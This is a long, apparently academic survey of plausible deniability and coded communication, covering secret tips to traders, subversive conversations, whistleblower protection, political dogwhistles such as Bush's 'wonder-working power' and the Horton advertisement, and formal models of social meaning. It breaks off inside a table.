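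High news can justify buying or holding but never selling. With single crossing, a trader who might sell gains from selling in the worse states and loses in the better ones. Without news, she expects to lose on average from selling, or she would already sell. High news makes the better states more likely, so selling is even less attractive.

This reasoning leads to the paper's first theorem. Let *f*(*x* | *s*) be the chance of news *x* in state *s*, and *h*(*x*, *y* | *s*) the chance of news *x* together with update *y*. Deniability holds exactly when, for every *y*:

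- If *f*(*x* | *s*) rises with *s*, *h*(*x*, *y* | *s*) never falls as *s* rises.
- If *f*(*x* | *s*) falls as *s* rises, *h*(*x*, *y* | *s*) never rises.
- If *f*(*x* | *s*) is the same in every state, so is *h*(*x*, *y* | *s*).
- If *f*(*x* | *s*) rises over some states and falls over others, *h*(*x*, *y* | *s*) can take any shape.

So when the news points in one direction, the update can strengthen or weaken its message but cannot reverse it. The rows of the table fit this rule, since the chances never fall from left to right after high news and never rise after low news.

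A combination that occurred only in state 2 would break the rule, because its probability would rise from state 1 to state 2 and then fall in state 3. In the example above, secrecy already rules out such a combination. The news is always high in state 3, so if high news and A occurred together only in state 2, the chief executive could never use A in state 3. He would then use A more often in some states than in others, and the update would no longer be secret.

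An example with noisier news shows what deniability adds. Let the chance of high news be 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 in states 1, 2 and 3, and let the chief executive use A a quarter of the time in each state. He uses A only with high news in state 2, and only with low news in states 1 and 3. The update is still secret, but a trader who sees high news and A now knows that the state is 2.

Suppose this trader gains $100 by selling in state 1 or 2 and loses $300 by selling in state 3. She would hold her shares with no news or with only the high news, but she sells after high news and A. The regulator can't read the code, but it can see that she sold on good news, and no preferences of the kind it knows she has could explain that.

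### The cutoff result

Cheng and colleagues also work out how much a sender can convey within both constraints. When the news points in one direction, the most informative schemes tell the receiver at most whether the state is above or below a cutoff. To see why, write the chances of high news in the first example as a list and split it into two steps:

(0, 1/2, 1) = (0, 1/2, 1/2) + (0, 0, 1/2)

The first step corresponds to A, from which the trader learns that the state is at least 2, and the second to B, from which she learns that it is 3. Any other way of splitting the list into parts that never fall would give her less information, so the scheme in the table is the best the chief executive can do.

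Requiring deniability can greatly reduce what the trader learns. A secret update can fully reveal the state if, for each kind of news, the probabilities of that news in the different states add up to no more than 1. Cheng and colleagues credit this result to Cavounidis and colleagues. Suppose favourable news has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in states 1, 2 and 3, unfavourable news has the reverse, and mixed news has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each set adds up to 1, so an update that only had to be secret could always reveal the state. If the trader's actions must also be deniable, then after favourable news she cannot learn from any update that the state is 1, nor that it is 2.

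Mixed public news makes state 2 more likely relative to both state 1, which gives some traders a reason to buy, and state 3, which gives others a reason to sell. Because mixed news can justify any action, it provides better cover than clear news, and deniability doesn't limit what an update may add to it.

### How much depends on what the observer knows

The trader's protection depends heavily on the regulator not knowing her preferences. If the regulator knew that the first trader gained $100 or lost $150 by buying, it would expect her to buy whenever the news was high. If she didn't buy after high news and A, it would know that she had heard something else.

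Without single crossing, deniability would also restrict the sender much less. The regulator would have to allow for traders who gain from selling a firm's shares when the firm does well, perhaps because of bets elsewhere, so even a sale on good news would have an innocent explanation. Cheng and colleagues say that stronger assumptions about preferences would also replace their simple rule with more complicated ones.

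An action passes the test if some preferences, however unusual, could explain it, and each action is judged separately. A regulator who kept records could detect more. The first trader buys only when prospects are good, while someone relying on high news alone would be right two times out of three. Without the update, the chance of ten correct purchases in a row would be about 2 per cent. The regulator could also compare the updates with the news. Over 100 periods, it would find A with high news or B with low news about 67 times, compared with an expected 50 if the updates and the news were unrelated.

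Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could expose the code, and suggest that the sender and receiver agree in advance to keep changing it. This would hide the pattern in the updates but not the trader's record of success. The sender and receiver also have to agree on the codes without leaving evidence. Investigators who suspect a tip can look for that agreement, much as prosecutors look beyond the words of a hinted bribe.

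### Conversations that the observer understands

*Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) models two people who want the same outcome and each have part of the information they need. They must share it without giving an observer grounds to object to their decision. They don't use a code, and the observer can read every message and understands it as well as they do.

In their main example, two managers are considering a mine. Manager X knows its economic benefit and Manager Y knows its environmental cost. Each is equally likely to be low, medium or high. The managers want to go ahead if the benefit at least equals the cost, whereas the public wants the mine only if the benefit exceeds the cost. The public will accept a decision to go ahead if there is at least an even chance that the benefit exceeds the cost. Antic and colleagues compare this threshold to the balance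 of probabilities in American civil cases.

If X announced a low benefit and Y then approved the mine, everyone would know that the benefit only equalled the cost. The managers can avoid this by talking in a particular order:

1. X says whether the benefit is medium, without saying whether it is low or high if it isn't. If it is medium, Y rejects the mine if the cost is high and otherwise approves it.
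2. If the benefit is not medium, Y approves the mine if the cost is low. Otherwise, Y leaves the decision to X without saying whether the cost is medium or high.
3. X then approves the mine if the benefit is high and rejects it if the benefit is low.

They can approve the mine at three points in this conversation. At each point, two equally likely possibilities remain, and the public would welcome one of them.

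| Who approves the mine | Possibility the public would welcome | Possibility it would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Y, in step 1 | Medium benefit, low cost | Medium benefit, medium cost |
| Y, in step 2 | High benefit, low cost | Low benefit, low cost |
| X, in step 3 | High benefit, medium cost | High benefit, high cost |

The managers make exactly the decisions they would have made in private, and a full transcript of their conversation would not show that they acted against the public interest. Antic and colleagues prove that such a conversation always exists when the benefit and cost are independent and identically distributed, the public approves whenever the benefit is at least as large as the cost, and the managers lean towards approval.

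In other cases, the managers cannot communicate safely. Suppose they want to approve a project if the benefit is high *or* the cost is low, while the public requires both, and each of these facts has a two-thirds chance of being true. The managers then favour approval in eight cases out of nine, and the public agrees with them in half of those eight. One manager who knew both facts could approve the project without explanation. Two managers who each know one fact cannot safely share the decision, because if X approves on learning that the benefit is high, any later approval by Y shows that the benefit was low. Antic and colleagues prove that a longer conversation wouldn't help.

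In this model, the public can know exactly what the managers want and still be unable to object, whereas the trader needs the regulator to be unsure of her preferences. Antic and colleagues assume that benefit and cost are independent, so Y learns nothing from X's message that the public doesn't also learn. They note that correlation between the managers' information could in effect let them encrypt their messages, which is how the chief executive communicates with the trader. Their observer can only listen, and a public inquiry that could question Y about the cost of the mine would be harder to satisfy.

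### Protecting whistleblowers

Deniability can also protect people who report wrongdoing. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) consider cases where anonymity is useless because so few people know what happened. If a police officer takes bribes on patrol, his partner may be the only witness. If their chief investigates only when the partner complains, the officer can infer from an investigation that she complained. He can therefore threaten to punish her if the chief investigates. The threat keeps her quiet, so he never has to carry it out.

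Their solution is for the chief to investigate some officers nobody has reported. An investigation then no longer proves that the officer's partner complained, and an officer who has committed to retaliating after any investigation will sometimes have to punish a partner who kept quiet.

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrative payoffs, an officer gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if he is investigated. Suppose that the chief investigates half of the officers whose partners report them. If she also investigates 1 per cent of those who are not reported, a corrupt officer who silences his partner loses only about 0.9 on average, including the cost of retaliation. He therefore takes bribes and his partner says nothing. If the chief investigates about 5 per cent of the unreported officers, the average loss rises to 5 and the officer no longer gains from corruption.

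The chief has to investigate some honest officers to achieve this. The policy also protects malicious partners who make false complaints, so a fall in complaints doesn't always mean that corruption has fallen. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend that the chief first investigate enough unreported officers to get people complaining, and then raise the investigation rates for reported and unreported officers in the same proportion. They prove that corruption then falls by at least the change in complaints, whether complaints rise or fall. For example, if the share of officers reported as corrupt moves from 12 to 8 per cent, the share who are corrupt has dropped by at least four percentage points.

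VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) describes a survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Researchers asked some workers directly whether their supervisor had harassed them. For others, the survey system changed a random share of "no" answers to "yes", so that a worker could blame the system for a complaint. After the researchers corrected for the changed answers, reports of sexual harassment were 7.7 per cent with this protection and 1.8 per cent without it. Reports of physical harassment were 5.7 and 1.5 per cent, and reports of threatening behaviour were 13.6 and 9.9 per cent. Spending extra time building trust with workers had no statistically significant effect by itself.

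These results are good evidence that deniability makes people more willing to complain. They are weaker evidence about how much harassment took place, because deniability also protects workers who make false complaints.

It also makes each complaint less informative. If the system changed one in five "no" answers to "yes" and 7.7 per cent of workers had answered "yes" themselves, only about 29 per cent of the recorded complaints would be genuine. The researchers suggest that an employer could respond to a complaint with training or a closer review, but should investigate further before dismissing anyone.

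Cheng and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers without random complaints or investigations. A compliance officer could use a report to decide how strongly to act if her other evidence already justified acting in that direction. But if she had no other evidence about whether misconduct had occurred, under their theorem she would have to act as if she had never received the report. This would be a serious drawback at the Bangladeshi firm, where victims seemed to be isolated. Only 8 per cent of production teams with at least one report of sexual harassment had a second worker who reported it.

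## Kinds of dogwhistle and what carries the hidden message

In his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. To most viewers this was a routine compliment. Many evangelical Christians would have recognised a phrase from a hymn, "There Is Power in the Blood", in which the power belongs to Christ. Bush needed evangelical votes, but an openly religious appeal would have worried other voters he needed, so he had to use the same words for both groups.

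Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, calls a dogwhistle overt if its target audience consciously recognises a message that other people miss. A covert dogwhistle influences listeners only as long as they don't notice its effect. Speakers can produce either kind intentionally or by accident.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Bush says "wonder-working power" to reach evangelicals | A candidate copies a rival's coded phrase without knowing what it signals |
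| Covert | An advertisement for George H. W. Bush in 1988 shows the face of Willie Horton, a Black convict | Journalists replay the advertisement in reports about the campaign |

The linguist Kimberly Witten defines a dogwhistle more narrowly, as a speech act designed to have two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message to part of the audience, which the rest don't know exists. Saul accepts this definition only for overt, intentional dogwhistles. It excludes unintentional dogwhistles, because nobody designed them, and covert ones, because no part of the audience knowingly receives a private message. It covers jokes for parents in children's cartoons, such as a reference to *Last Tango in Paris* that Saul noticed in Bugs Bunny. Henderson and McCready instead distinguish dogwhistles that only signal what kind of person is speaking from those that also change what the words convey.

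### Messages for listeners who know the code

Saul suggests that evangelicals could have understood "wonder-working power" in two ways. They might have mentally replaced it with "the power of Christ", or concluded only that Bush spoke their language and was one of them. When she presented the example in the United States, some Christians thought the first interpretation was exactly right, while others said it would make the sentence heretical. The choice of phrase was probably deliberate. *The appealing power of dogwhistles* (Schuurman, 2024) reports that Bush's speechwriters admitted they often used phrases that would appeal to evangelicals but that secular listeners would miss.

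Another of Bush's dogwhistles works more like the driver's hint. In a 2004 presidential debate, he criticised the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, in which the Supreme Court held that no Black person could be a US citizen. This puzzled many viewers, who already assumed he opposed slavery. But opponents of abortion often compare *Dred Scott* with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion rights. A listener who knew this could reason that the remark was relevant only if Bush also wanted the court to overturn *Roe*.

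Saul uses the same phrase, *Dred Scott*, to show how someone could produce an overt dogwhistle by accident. In her invented debate, a left-wing candidate hears a rival condemn the decision and worries that staying silent will look like support for slavery. The candidate condemns it too, and anti-abortion voters get the false impression that the candidate is on their side.

The political scientist Bethany Albertson (2015) compared explicit religious appeals, coded ones and similar messages with no religious reference. Both kinds of religious appeal persuaded listeners who shared the speaker's religious background. Other listeners did not find the explicit appeal persuasive, but they responded to the coded one as well as they did to the message without religion. An overt dogwhistle needs both results, so that the speaker gains support from one audience without losing it from the other.

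Dogwhistling may weaken a politician's claim to a mandate. Robert Goodin and Michael Saward argue that a party which wins by hinting at a policy to some voters cannot say that the electorate approved the policy, because its other supporters didn't know about it. They think the party still has a mandate to govern. Saul doubts that it has even that mandate if many people voted on a single issue, such as abortion, and the party had given them conflicting messages about it.

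### Appeals that work only if listeners miss them

The Horton advertisement attacked Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1988 and governor of Massachusetts. Horton was serving a life sentence there for murder when he escaped during a weekend release. He then raped a woman and stabbed her partner in the couple's home. The advertisement blamed Dukakis for the release scheme and never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton.

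Saul's account of its effect relies on the political scientist Tali Mendelberg's book *The Race Card* (2001). Mendelberg argues that openly racist appeals became unacceptable in American politics after the 1960s, when most white voters no longer wanted to think of themselves as racist. But many still held beliefs that psychologists call racial resentment: that Black Americans face little discrimination, don't work hard enough, demand too much and have received more than they deserve. An advertisement could make these beliefs affect a voter's choice if the voter did not notice the connection with race.

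Dukakis had been well ahead in the polls, but his support fell as the advertisement spread. It began to recover after Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, called the advertisement racist in October. The polls alone are weak evidence of the advertisement's effect, because many other things happen during a campaign, but survey data from the time are more informative. Greater exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, although it did not make voters more resentful. After Jackson's accusation, the connection between resentment and support for Bush began to weaken.

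Saul concludes that a covert dogwhistle is a covert perlocutionary act. A speaker performs a perlocutionary act by having an effect on the audience, such as frightening or persuading them. The act is covert if it fails once the audience recognises that the speaker intended this effect, as most attempts to deceive do. The driver's veiled bribe, by contrast, works only if the corrupt officer recognises what the driver intends.

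The advertisement ran only briefly and in a small area. Most people saw it because news programmes replayed it in stories about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls these broadcasts "amplifier" dogwhistles because many of the journalists spread the advertisement's effect without meaning to appeal to racial attitudes. She holds people accountable for the effects of what they repeat, though she does not hold the journalists responsible for the original advertisement. Fus Holmedal (2026) similarly argues that plausible deniability helps manipulative speech spread and makes it seem more acceptable.

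### What the priming experiments measured

In racial priming, a message makes people's existing racial attitudes matter more to some other judgement. This can happen without changing the average opinion. In the following invented example, equal numbers of people with low and high racial resentment choose between spending money on prisons and on anti-poverty programmes.

| Wording of the question | Low resentment, choose prisons | High resentment, choose prisons | Everyone |
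|---|---|---|---|
| "Violent criminals" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Violent inner city criminals" | 35% | 65% | 50% |

A poll that reported only the last column would show no effect. Hurwitz and Peffley (2005) asked people this question with or without the words "inner city" and found a similar pattern. Racial attitudes were unrelated to people's answers when the question left those words out. When it included them, people who held negative stereotypes of Black Americans and thought the justice system was fair were more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views were less likely to.

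The political scientist Ismail White (2007) compared the phrase "inner city" with an open reference to race. Participants read a news story in which a Democratic congressman defended food stamps as a safety net for "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of white participants' opposition only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most resentful were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least resentful. In Mendelberg's experiments, racial resentment likewise predicted people's policy preferences after an implicitly racial advertisement but not after an explicitly racial one.

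Nicholas Valentino and colleagues (2002) varied pictures instead of words. Every version of their advertisement for George W. Bush had the same narration, which criticised wasteful government programmes and an unfair health care system. Among people who watched a non-political advertisement, racial resentment had little effect on which candidate they preferred. It had more effect among those who watched the Bush advertisement, even when the pictures showed only things like medical files and the Statue of Liberty. The effect was strongest when the pictures showed Black people receiving government help. It disappeared when they showed Black people in ways that contradicted the stereotype, such as a family using a computer while the narrator talked about families.

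Saul takes the result for neutral pictures as clear evidence that "government spending" has itself become a racial dogwhistle, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of that phrase. The comparison group saw nothing about politics, so the effect could have come from the mention of Democrats, taxes or health care, or just from being reminded of the election. Testing the phrase would require two political advertisements that differed only in whether they included it.

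The experiments show that racial attitudes mattered more, but not that people were unaware of this, as Saul's definition of a covert dogwhistle requires. Participants who read about "inner city families" may have thought of Black families and felt free to oppose the programme because they had another reason to give. Mendelberg's argument allows for this. Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, explains that a coded phrase gives deniability to the audience as well as the speaker. A voter can say that he objects to the cost of helping the urban poor, and may even believe it. Jackson's accusation would weaken the advertisement on this account too, by making the excuse less convincing.

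An experiment could partly separate these explanations by promising some participants complete anonymity. If people only want an excuse to give others, prejudice should predict these participants' opposition to helping "African American" families as strongly as their opposition to helping "inner city" families. If it doesn't, people might be unaware that prejudice influences them, or they might want an excuse for themselves.

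### Whether racial appeals still need disguise

Later experiments cast doubt on Mendelberg's contrast between implicit and explicit appeals. Gregory Huber and John Lapinski (2006) ran two experiments with more than 6,300 people. Participants tended to reject explicit racial appeals, as Mendelberg predicted, but implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at making racial resentment affect their opinions. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain that result. Huber and Lapinski attributed the difference from Mendelberg's results partly to education, which influenced both how readily people drew on racial attitudes and whether they accepted the message. They and Mendelberg debated the experiments in *Perspectives on Politics* in 2008.

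Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018) ran four nationally representative survey experiments and found that racial attitudes had a large effect on opinions whether the message was explicit or implicit. Many people recognised hostile racial content and were not disturbed by it. If racial attitudes already shape people's views on crime and welfare, neither kind of appeal would add much to their effect. The results therefore don't necessarily mean that explicit appeals now prime those attitudes as well as implicit ones once did.

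Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer (2019) measured white Americans' racial attitudes two weeks before showing them political messages, so that the questions about race would not prime their responses. In two experiments, implicit appeals influenced the policy views of racially resentful people, mainly liberals. Resentful conservatives may have been less affected because they already held the views the messages encouraged. Wetts and Willer had not predicted this pattern, so it needs more testing than a predicted one would.

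These results challenge the covert half of Saul's classification, which requires an appeal to fail once people notice it. That requirement may fit the voters of 1988 better than those of today, or fit only voters who would be ashamed of a racial motive. Saul herself writes that after Donald Trump's rise she was no longer convinced that voters would reject a racial appeal they recognised. O'Donnell (2020), in *When Code Words Aren't Coded*, argues that theories of coded language cannot explain why explicit racism succeeds in mainstream politics.

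Coded phrases are still relevant, however. In survey data from the 2016 election, warmth towards the police had no significant relationship with how people voted overall, but it did affect the choice between Trump and Hillary Clinton among people with high racial resentment. Drakulich and colleagues (2020) interpret this as evidence that Trump's talk of "law and order" worked as a dogwhistle. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because resentful voters may have connected the police with race without hearing the phrase from Trump.

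### Paul Ryan's "inner cities"

In a radio interview in March 2014, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular". He said generations of men there were not working or learning the value of work. Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, called this "a thinly veiled racial attack" and said "inner city" and "culture" were code words for "black". Ryan replied that his comment had nothing to do with race and that he was also talking about rural poverty. The rural poverty claim fits poorly with "in our inner cities in particular", but "inner city" still has an ordinary meaning that doesn't refer to race.

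The message in Ryan's remark was not hidden from his opponents, so the remark does not meet Witten's definition, but he could still deny having meant it. The post *dog whistles*, sent to a linguists' mailing list that April, observed that people had begun to use the term for any indirect language, particularly about race, that a speaker could deny, whether or not the general audience understood it.

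An account of how "inner city" conveys something about race should explain why Ryan could deny it and predict whether another phrase for the same places would have the same effect. The wording of "wonder-working power" is clearly essential, since "miraculous power" would not remind anyone of the hymn. It is less certain that the wording of "inner city" is essential. White's experiment used "poor" and "African American" families as alternatives, but these refer to different groups of people, so it did not test another phrase for the same group.

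### A hidden meaning in the words

Stanley (2015) argues in *How propaganda works* that propaganda can exclude a group from respect by making an audience lose empathy for it. He thinks words such as "welfare" do this through "not-at-issue" meaning, which a sentence adds to the conversation without putting it up for discussion. For example, "John stopped smoking" asserts that John doesn't smoke now, but also takes for granted that he used to. Stanley argues that if news reports repeatedly show poor Black people while discussing welfare, the stereotype that Black people are lazy becomes part of the word's not-at-issue meaning.

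This would explain why wording matters, because two words for the same thing can have different not-at-issue meanings. But it makes Ryan's denial hard to explain. Someone who says "John stopped smoking" cannot add "he never smoked" without contradiction. Khoo points out that a speaker can say, "Food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white," without contradiction, even if it is false, but not that most of those families are wealthy suburbanites. The racial message is therefore unlikely to be a fixed part of the phrase's meaning. Experiments on misleading speech also found that listeners gave speakers no more leeway for a false presupposition than for a false statement, so a message of this kind should have given Ryan little protection.

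Saul objects that Stanley's account also gets the effects wrong. The phrase "inner city" made people with liberal racial views less likely to choose prisons, which it should not do if it always conveys a negative stereotype. And if a Black speaker told a Black audience that his mother relied on welfare while studying engineering, and that her degree then got the family out of poverty, he would be unlikely to suggest that Black people are lazy.

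### No code, only inference

Khoo argues that code words have no hidden meaning at all. Listeners combine what the speaker says with what they already believe:

1. The speaker says that a programme will help inner city families.
2. The listener believes that most inner city families are poor and Black.
3. The listener infers that the programme will help poor Black families.

The speaker need not intend this inference or know that listeners will make it. In an example of the same pattern from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone says that John went outside without an umbrella. Anyone who believes it is raining will infer that John got wet, but the speaker has not said so and can deny having meant it without contradiction.

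This easily explains Ryan's deniability. It also explains why the effect varied in the prison question, since people with different racial attitudes would respond differently to the same inference. But if listeners' beliefs are about the places, any phrase for those places should lead to the same conclusion. Khoo suggests testing this by replacing "inner city families" in White's story with families in "densely populated, high crime, urban areas".

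If the longer phrase, "densely populated urban areas", had no effect, Khoo would add that people's beliefs about something can depend on how they think about it. In an example he borrows, Andy treats Charing Cross Road in London as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south when he goes there by train. Someone might likewise think of Black residents on hearing "inner city" but not on hearing the longer phrase. This is plausible, but the theory could then fit either result unless Khoo specified in advance which phrases bring which beliefs to mind.

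Alternatively, "inner city" may trigger a mental association with race, without any inference. Khoo notes that merely mentioning the phrase should then be enough to produce the effect. He proposes testing this with a version of the story in which the congressman says that his colleagues talk about the "inner city" to scare voters, and accuses them of dogwhistling. The result would be hard to interpret, because the accusation may itself weaken the effect, as Jackson's seems to have done. Khoo also suggests showing the phrase too briefly for people to notice, which would avoid that problem. He accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to choose between inference and association.

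### Two ways of using the same phrase

Quaranto's *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* explains dogwhistles by the practices of communities rather than by individual speakers or listeners. A phrase can carry a hidden message if there are two practices for using it, one known to all competent speakers and the other only to some, and both make sense in the same situation. In some American hospitals, for example, staff page "Dr. Strong" to ask security for help with a combative patient, while visitors assume the page is for a doctor.

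Speakers can send a hidden message without intending to, and intending to send one is not always enough. Someone who says "states' rights" to send a racist message will fail if nobody in the audience knows that use of the phrase. A speaker who tries to send such a message but mistakenly says "Social Security" instead of "welfare" will also fail, because Americans have no practice of using "Social Security" as a racial code. But someone who innocently repeats "law and order" can send a message that earlier speakers attached to it. Richard Nixon used the phrase in 1968 to present civil rights protesters as criminals, and white supremacists had used it long before.

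Quaranto's account explains both why Ryan could deny the coded meaning and why the wording matters. Ryan could claim to be following the ordinary practice, and a new description of the same places would have no coded practice associated with it. The account explains less about what happens in the listener's mind. People who know a coded use of "inner city" could still connect the phrase to a view about prisons by inference or by association, so Quaranto's theory could be combined with either.

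Quaranto's theory differs most clearly from Khoo's when a phrase is new. Suppose a politician complains about idleness "within two miles of City Hall", in a city where most people know that this area is largely Black. Khoo would expect listeners to make the racial inference the first time they heard the phrase. Quaranto's theory does not cover one-off hints, so it cannot explain how a dogwhistle begins. If the phrase had an immediate effect that did not grow with repetition, an existing practice would matter less than she thinks.

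The accounts also lead to different judgements of Ryan. If Stanley is right, Ryan conveyed a racial stereotype whatever he intended. For Khoo, Ryan implied something about race only if he meant listeners to infer it, which is hard to prove. Quaranto suggests that critics could instead hold a politician responsible for helping a harmful practice continue, or for failing to consider how an audience would hear his words. They could make either complaint against Ryan even if they accepted his denial.

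## Models in which listeners infer the speaker's persona

When Paul Ryan spoke of "inner cities", his critics drew conclusions about Ryan as well as about the places he meant. Listeners often form a view of a speaker from his choice of words, even when other words would have meant the same thing. Several models of dogwhistles build on this habit. In these models, a coded phrase shows some listeners the speaker's persona, the kind of person he presents himself as being, while others notice nothing.

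Pronunciation gives the clearest evidence that listeners infer a speaker's persona, because "working" and "workin'" mean the same thing. *A Formal Semantics for Social Meaning* (Burnett, 2023) describes experiments in which people hear one of two recordings of the same speaker that differ only in a detail such as this ending. In one experiment, the linguist Kathryn Campbell-Kibler played recordings of eight speakers to 124 people. All eight sounded more educated and articulate with "-ing". Listeners were also more likely to think one man was gay when he used "-ing", but the ending made no such difference for the other seven speakers. Listeners apparently combine the pronunciation with what they already believe about the speaker.

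### Burnett's social meaning game

In *Sociolinguistic Interaction and Identity Construction* (2017), Burnett adapted the RSA model so that the listener infers the speaker's persona instead of a fact about the world. In her social meaning game, the listener makes this inference from the speaker's choice between variants, which are different ways of saying the same thing.

The game has to explain why Barack Obama's use of "-in'" varied with the setting. Davis and Winterstein (2027), in *Beyond Personae*, report figures from the linguist William Labov: Obama used it about 72 per cent of the time at a White House barbecue, 33 per cent when he answered journalists' questions afterwards, and only about 3 per cent at formal events such as the Democratic National Convention.

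The game starts with properties that a speaker might have. Suppose that he can be competent or incompetent, and friendly or aloof. This gives four personas. Suppose also that listeners associate "-ing" with being competent and aloof, and "-in'" with being incompetent and friendly. Burnett treats a variant as compatible with every persona that has at least one of its associated properties:

| Persona | Properties | Compatible with "-ing" | Compatible with "-in'" |
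|---|---|---|---|
| Cool guy | Competent, friendly | Yes | Yes |
| Stern leader | Competent, aloof | Yes | No |
| Doofus | Incompetent, friendly | No | Yes |
| Arrogant fool | Incompetent, aloof | Yes | Yes |

The game then proceeds in four steps:

1. The listener begins with a prior belief in each persona, Pr(π).
2. On hearing a variant *v*, she rules out any persona that is incompatible with it and rescales the others to add up to 1. This gives Pr(π | *v*).
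3. The speaker scores each variant by how strongly it would make her believe in the persona he wants: U(*v*, π) = ln Pr(π | *v*). He chooses higher-scoring variants more often: P_S(*v* | π) ∝ exp(α × U(*v*, π)). As in RSA, α controls how consistently he picks the best one.
4. A listener who expects speakers to choose this way applies Bayes' rule: P_L(π | *v*) ∝ Pr(π) × P_S(*v* | π).

Suppose that Obama wants to come across as the cool guy. Both endings are compatible with that persona, but "-in'" rules out the stern leader and "-ing" rules out the doofus. Write *s* and *d* for the listener's prior beliefs in those two. Her belief in the cool guy is divided by 1 − *s* after "-in'" and by 1 − *d* after "-ing", so the odds that Obama says "-in'" are:

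[ (1 − *d*) / (1 − *s*) ]^α

He should therefore use the ending that rules out the likelier misconception. With α set to 10, the following invented beliefs reproduce his figures:

| Setting | Obama's use of "-in'" | Belief in stern leader | Belief in doofus | Predicted use of "-in'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 72% | 30% | 23% | 72% |
| Journalists | 33% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Formal events | 3% | 15% | 40% | 3% |

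The last row is hard to believe, since few delegates at a Democratic convention would have given a 40 per cent chance that Obama was a doofus. He may have wanted a different persona there. A speaker who wants to be the stern leader never says "-in'" in this game. If the delegates held the same beliefs about Obama as the journalists did, but he aimed for the stern leader 91 per cent of the time and the cool guy otherwise, he would again say "-in'" 3 per cent of the time.

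Burnett's fuller version allows such mixtures. It gives each persona a value, and the speaker aims for the more valuable ones more often. In an example that Davis and Winterstein borrow from her, the cool guy has a value of 2, the stern leader and the doofus 1 each, and the arrogant persona 0. If the speaker chooses personas by the same exponential rule used for variants, with α at 1, the speaker would aim for the cool guy 53 per cent of the time. The fuller version is more realistic, but it also makes Obama's figures easier to fit. We can't tell from his pronunciation alone whether he changed his aims or his view of the audience.

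### How well the game fits other speakers

Burnett applied the game to Chantal Gratton's interviews with two non-binary people, Flynn and Casey. In a public coffee shop, Flynn, who was assigned female at birth, used "-in'" 80 per cent of the time, while Casey, who was assigned male at birth, used "-ing" 89 per cent of the time. In queer-friendly places, both used the two endings about equally. Gratton concluded that in public Flynn and Casey were distancing themselves from the gender that strangers would assume.

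For Flynn in the coffee shop, Burnett set the listener's prior probability of a feminine persona at 70 per cent and assumed that Flynn wanted to seem competent, casual and masculine. With α at 10, the game predicts that Flynn will use "-in'" 79 per cent of the time in the coffee shop and 50 per cent in the queer-friendly setting. These predictions are close to Gratton's figures of 80 and 56 per cent, but Burnett chose α to fit the data. Burnett also based the priors on Gratton's description of the interviews, because nobody had measured what strangers believed.

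The comparison with a simpler analysis is more informative. If "-ing" signalled only competence and "-in'" only incompetence, a speaker who wanted to seem competent would never use "-in'", whatever the value of α. Flynn used "-in'" most of the time, so either the simpler analysis is wrong or Burnett has misidentified the persona Flynn wanted.

The model's prediction depends heavily on which persona the speaker is assumed to want. Burnett assumed that Casey wanted to seem competent, delicate and feminine, in which case the model predicts "-ing" every time. If Casey had wanted to seem casual instead of delicate, the same priors would predict "-ing" 79 per cent of the time. The observed rate, 89 per cent, is about halfway between the two. Burnett's book extends the method by using a collection of recorded speech to compare analyses of *du tout* and *pantoute*, two Montréal French expressions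 for "at all".

Burnett's other test concerns how different listeners interpret the same pronunciation. Erez Levon had found that listeners judged British men less competent when their voices were higher. Listeners with traditional views of male roles also judged these men less masculine, while other listeners did not. Burnett assumes that high pitch signals only incompetence, but that traditional listeners start out believing incompetent masculine men are rare, with a prior of 5 per cent for each such persona and 15 per cent for every other. After hearing a high voice, these listeners assign a 75 per cent probability to the speaker having a feminine persona, compared with 50 per cent for listeners who started without that belief.

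The game reproduces Levon's pattern, though Burnett chose the priors with Levon's results in mind. It also shows how listeners can interpret the same signal differently even though it has only one meaning. A politician who knew that his audience differed in this way could use such a signal deliberately.

### Adding up the audience

Henderson and McCready (2018), in *How dogwhistles work*, asked what kind of meaning a dogwhistle carries, how some hearers but not others recover it, and how an expression acquires it. They developed their answers in the book *Signaling Without Saying* (2024). McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, presented a version of their model that changes Burnett's game in two ways.

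Listeners in the new model can disagree about how closely a phrase is associated with a persona. Each has her own estimate of how likely a speaker with persona *p* is to use message *m*, and updates accordingly:

P(*p* | *m*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*m* | *p*)

The speaker also has to please a whole audience. For one listener *L*, his score is:

U(*m*, *L*) = Σ P(*p* | *m*) × [ 1 + ν_S(*p*) + ν_L(*p*) ]

The sum runs over the personas compatible with the message. ν_S(*p*) is how much the speaker likes to present persona *p*, and ν_L(*p*), which can be negative, is how much the listener approves of it. The speaker's total score is the sum over all the listeners. The 1 inside the brackets doesn't affect his choice as long as each listener's beliefs add up to 1.

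In the following invented example, only the listeners' approval counts. Savvy listeners, who know what the coded phrase signals, make up 30 per cent of the audience and value the hidden persona at +1. Naive listeners make up the other 70 per cent and value it at −3. Both groups value every other persona at 0.

| What the speaker says | Savvy listeners' belief in the persona | Naive listeners' belief | From savvy listeners | From naive listeners | Expected utility |
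|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open statement | 1 | 1 | +0.30 | −2.10 | −1.80 |
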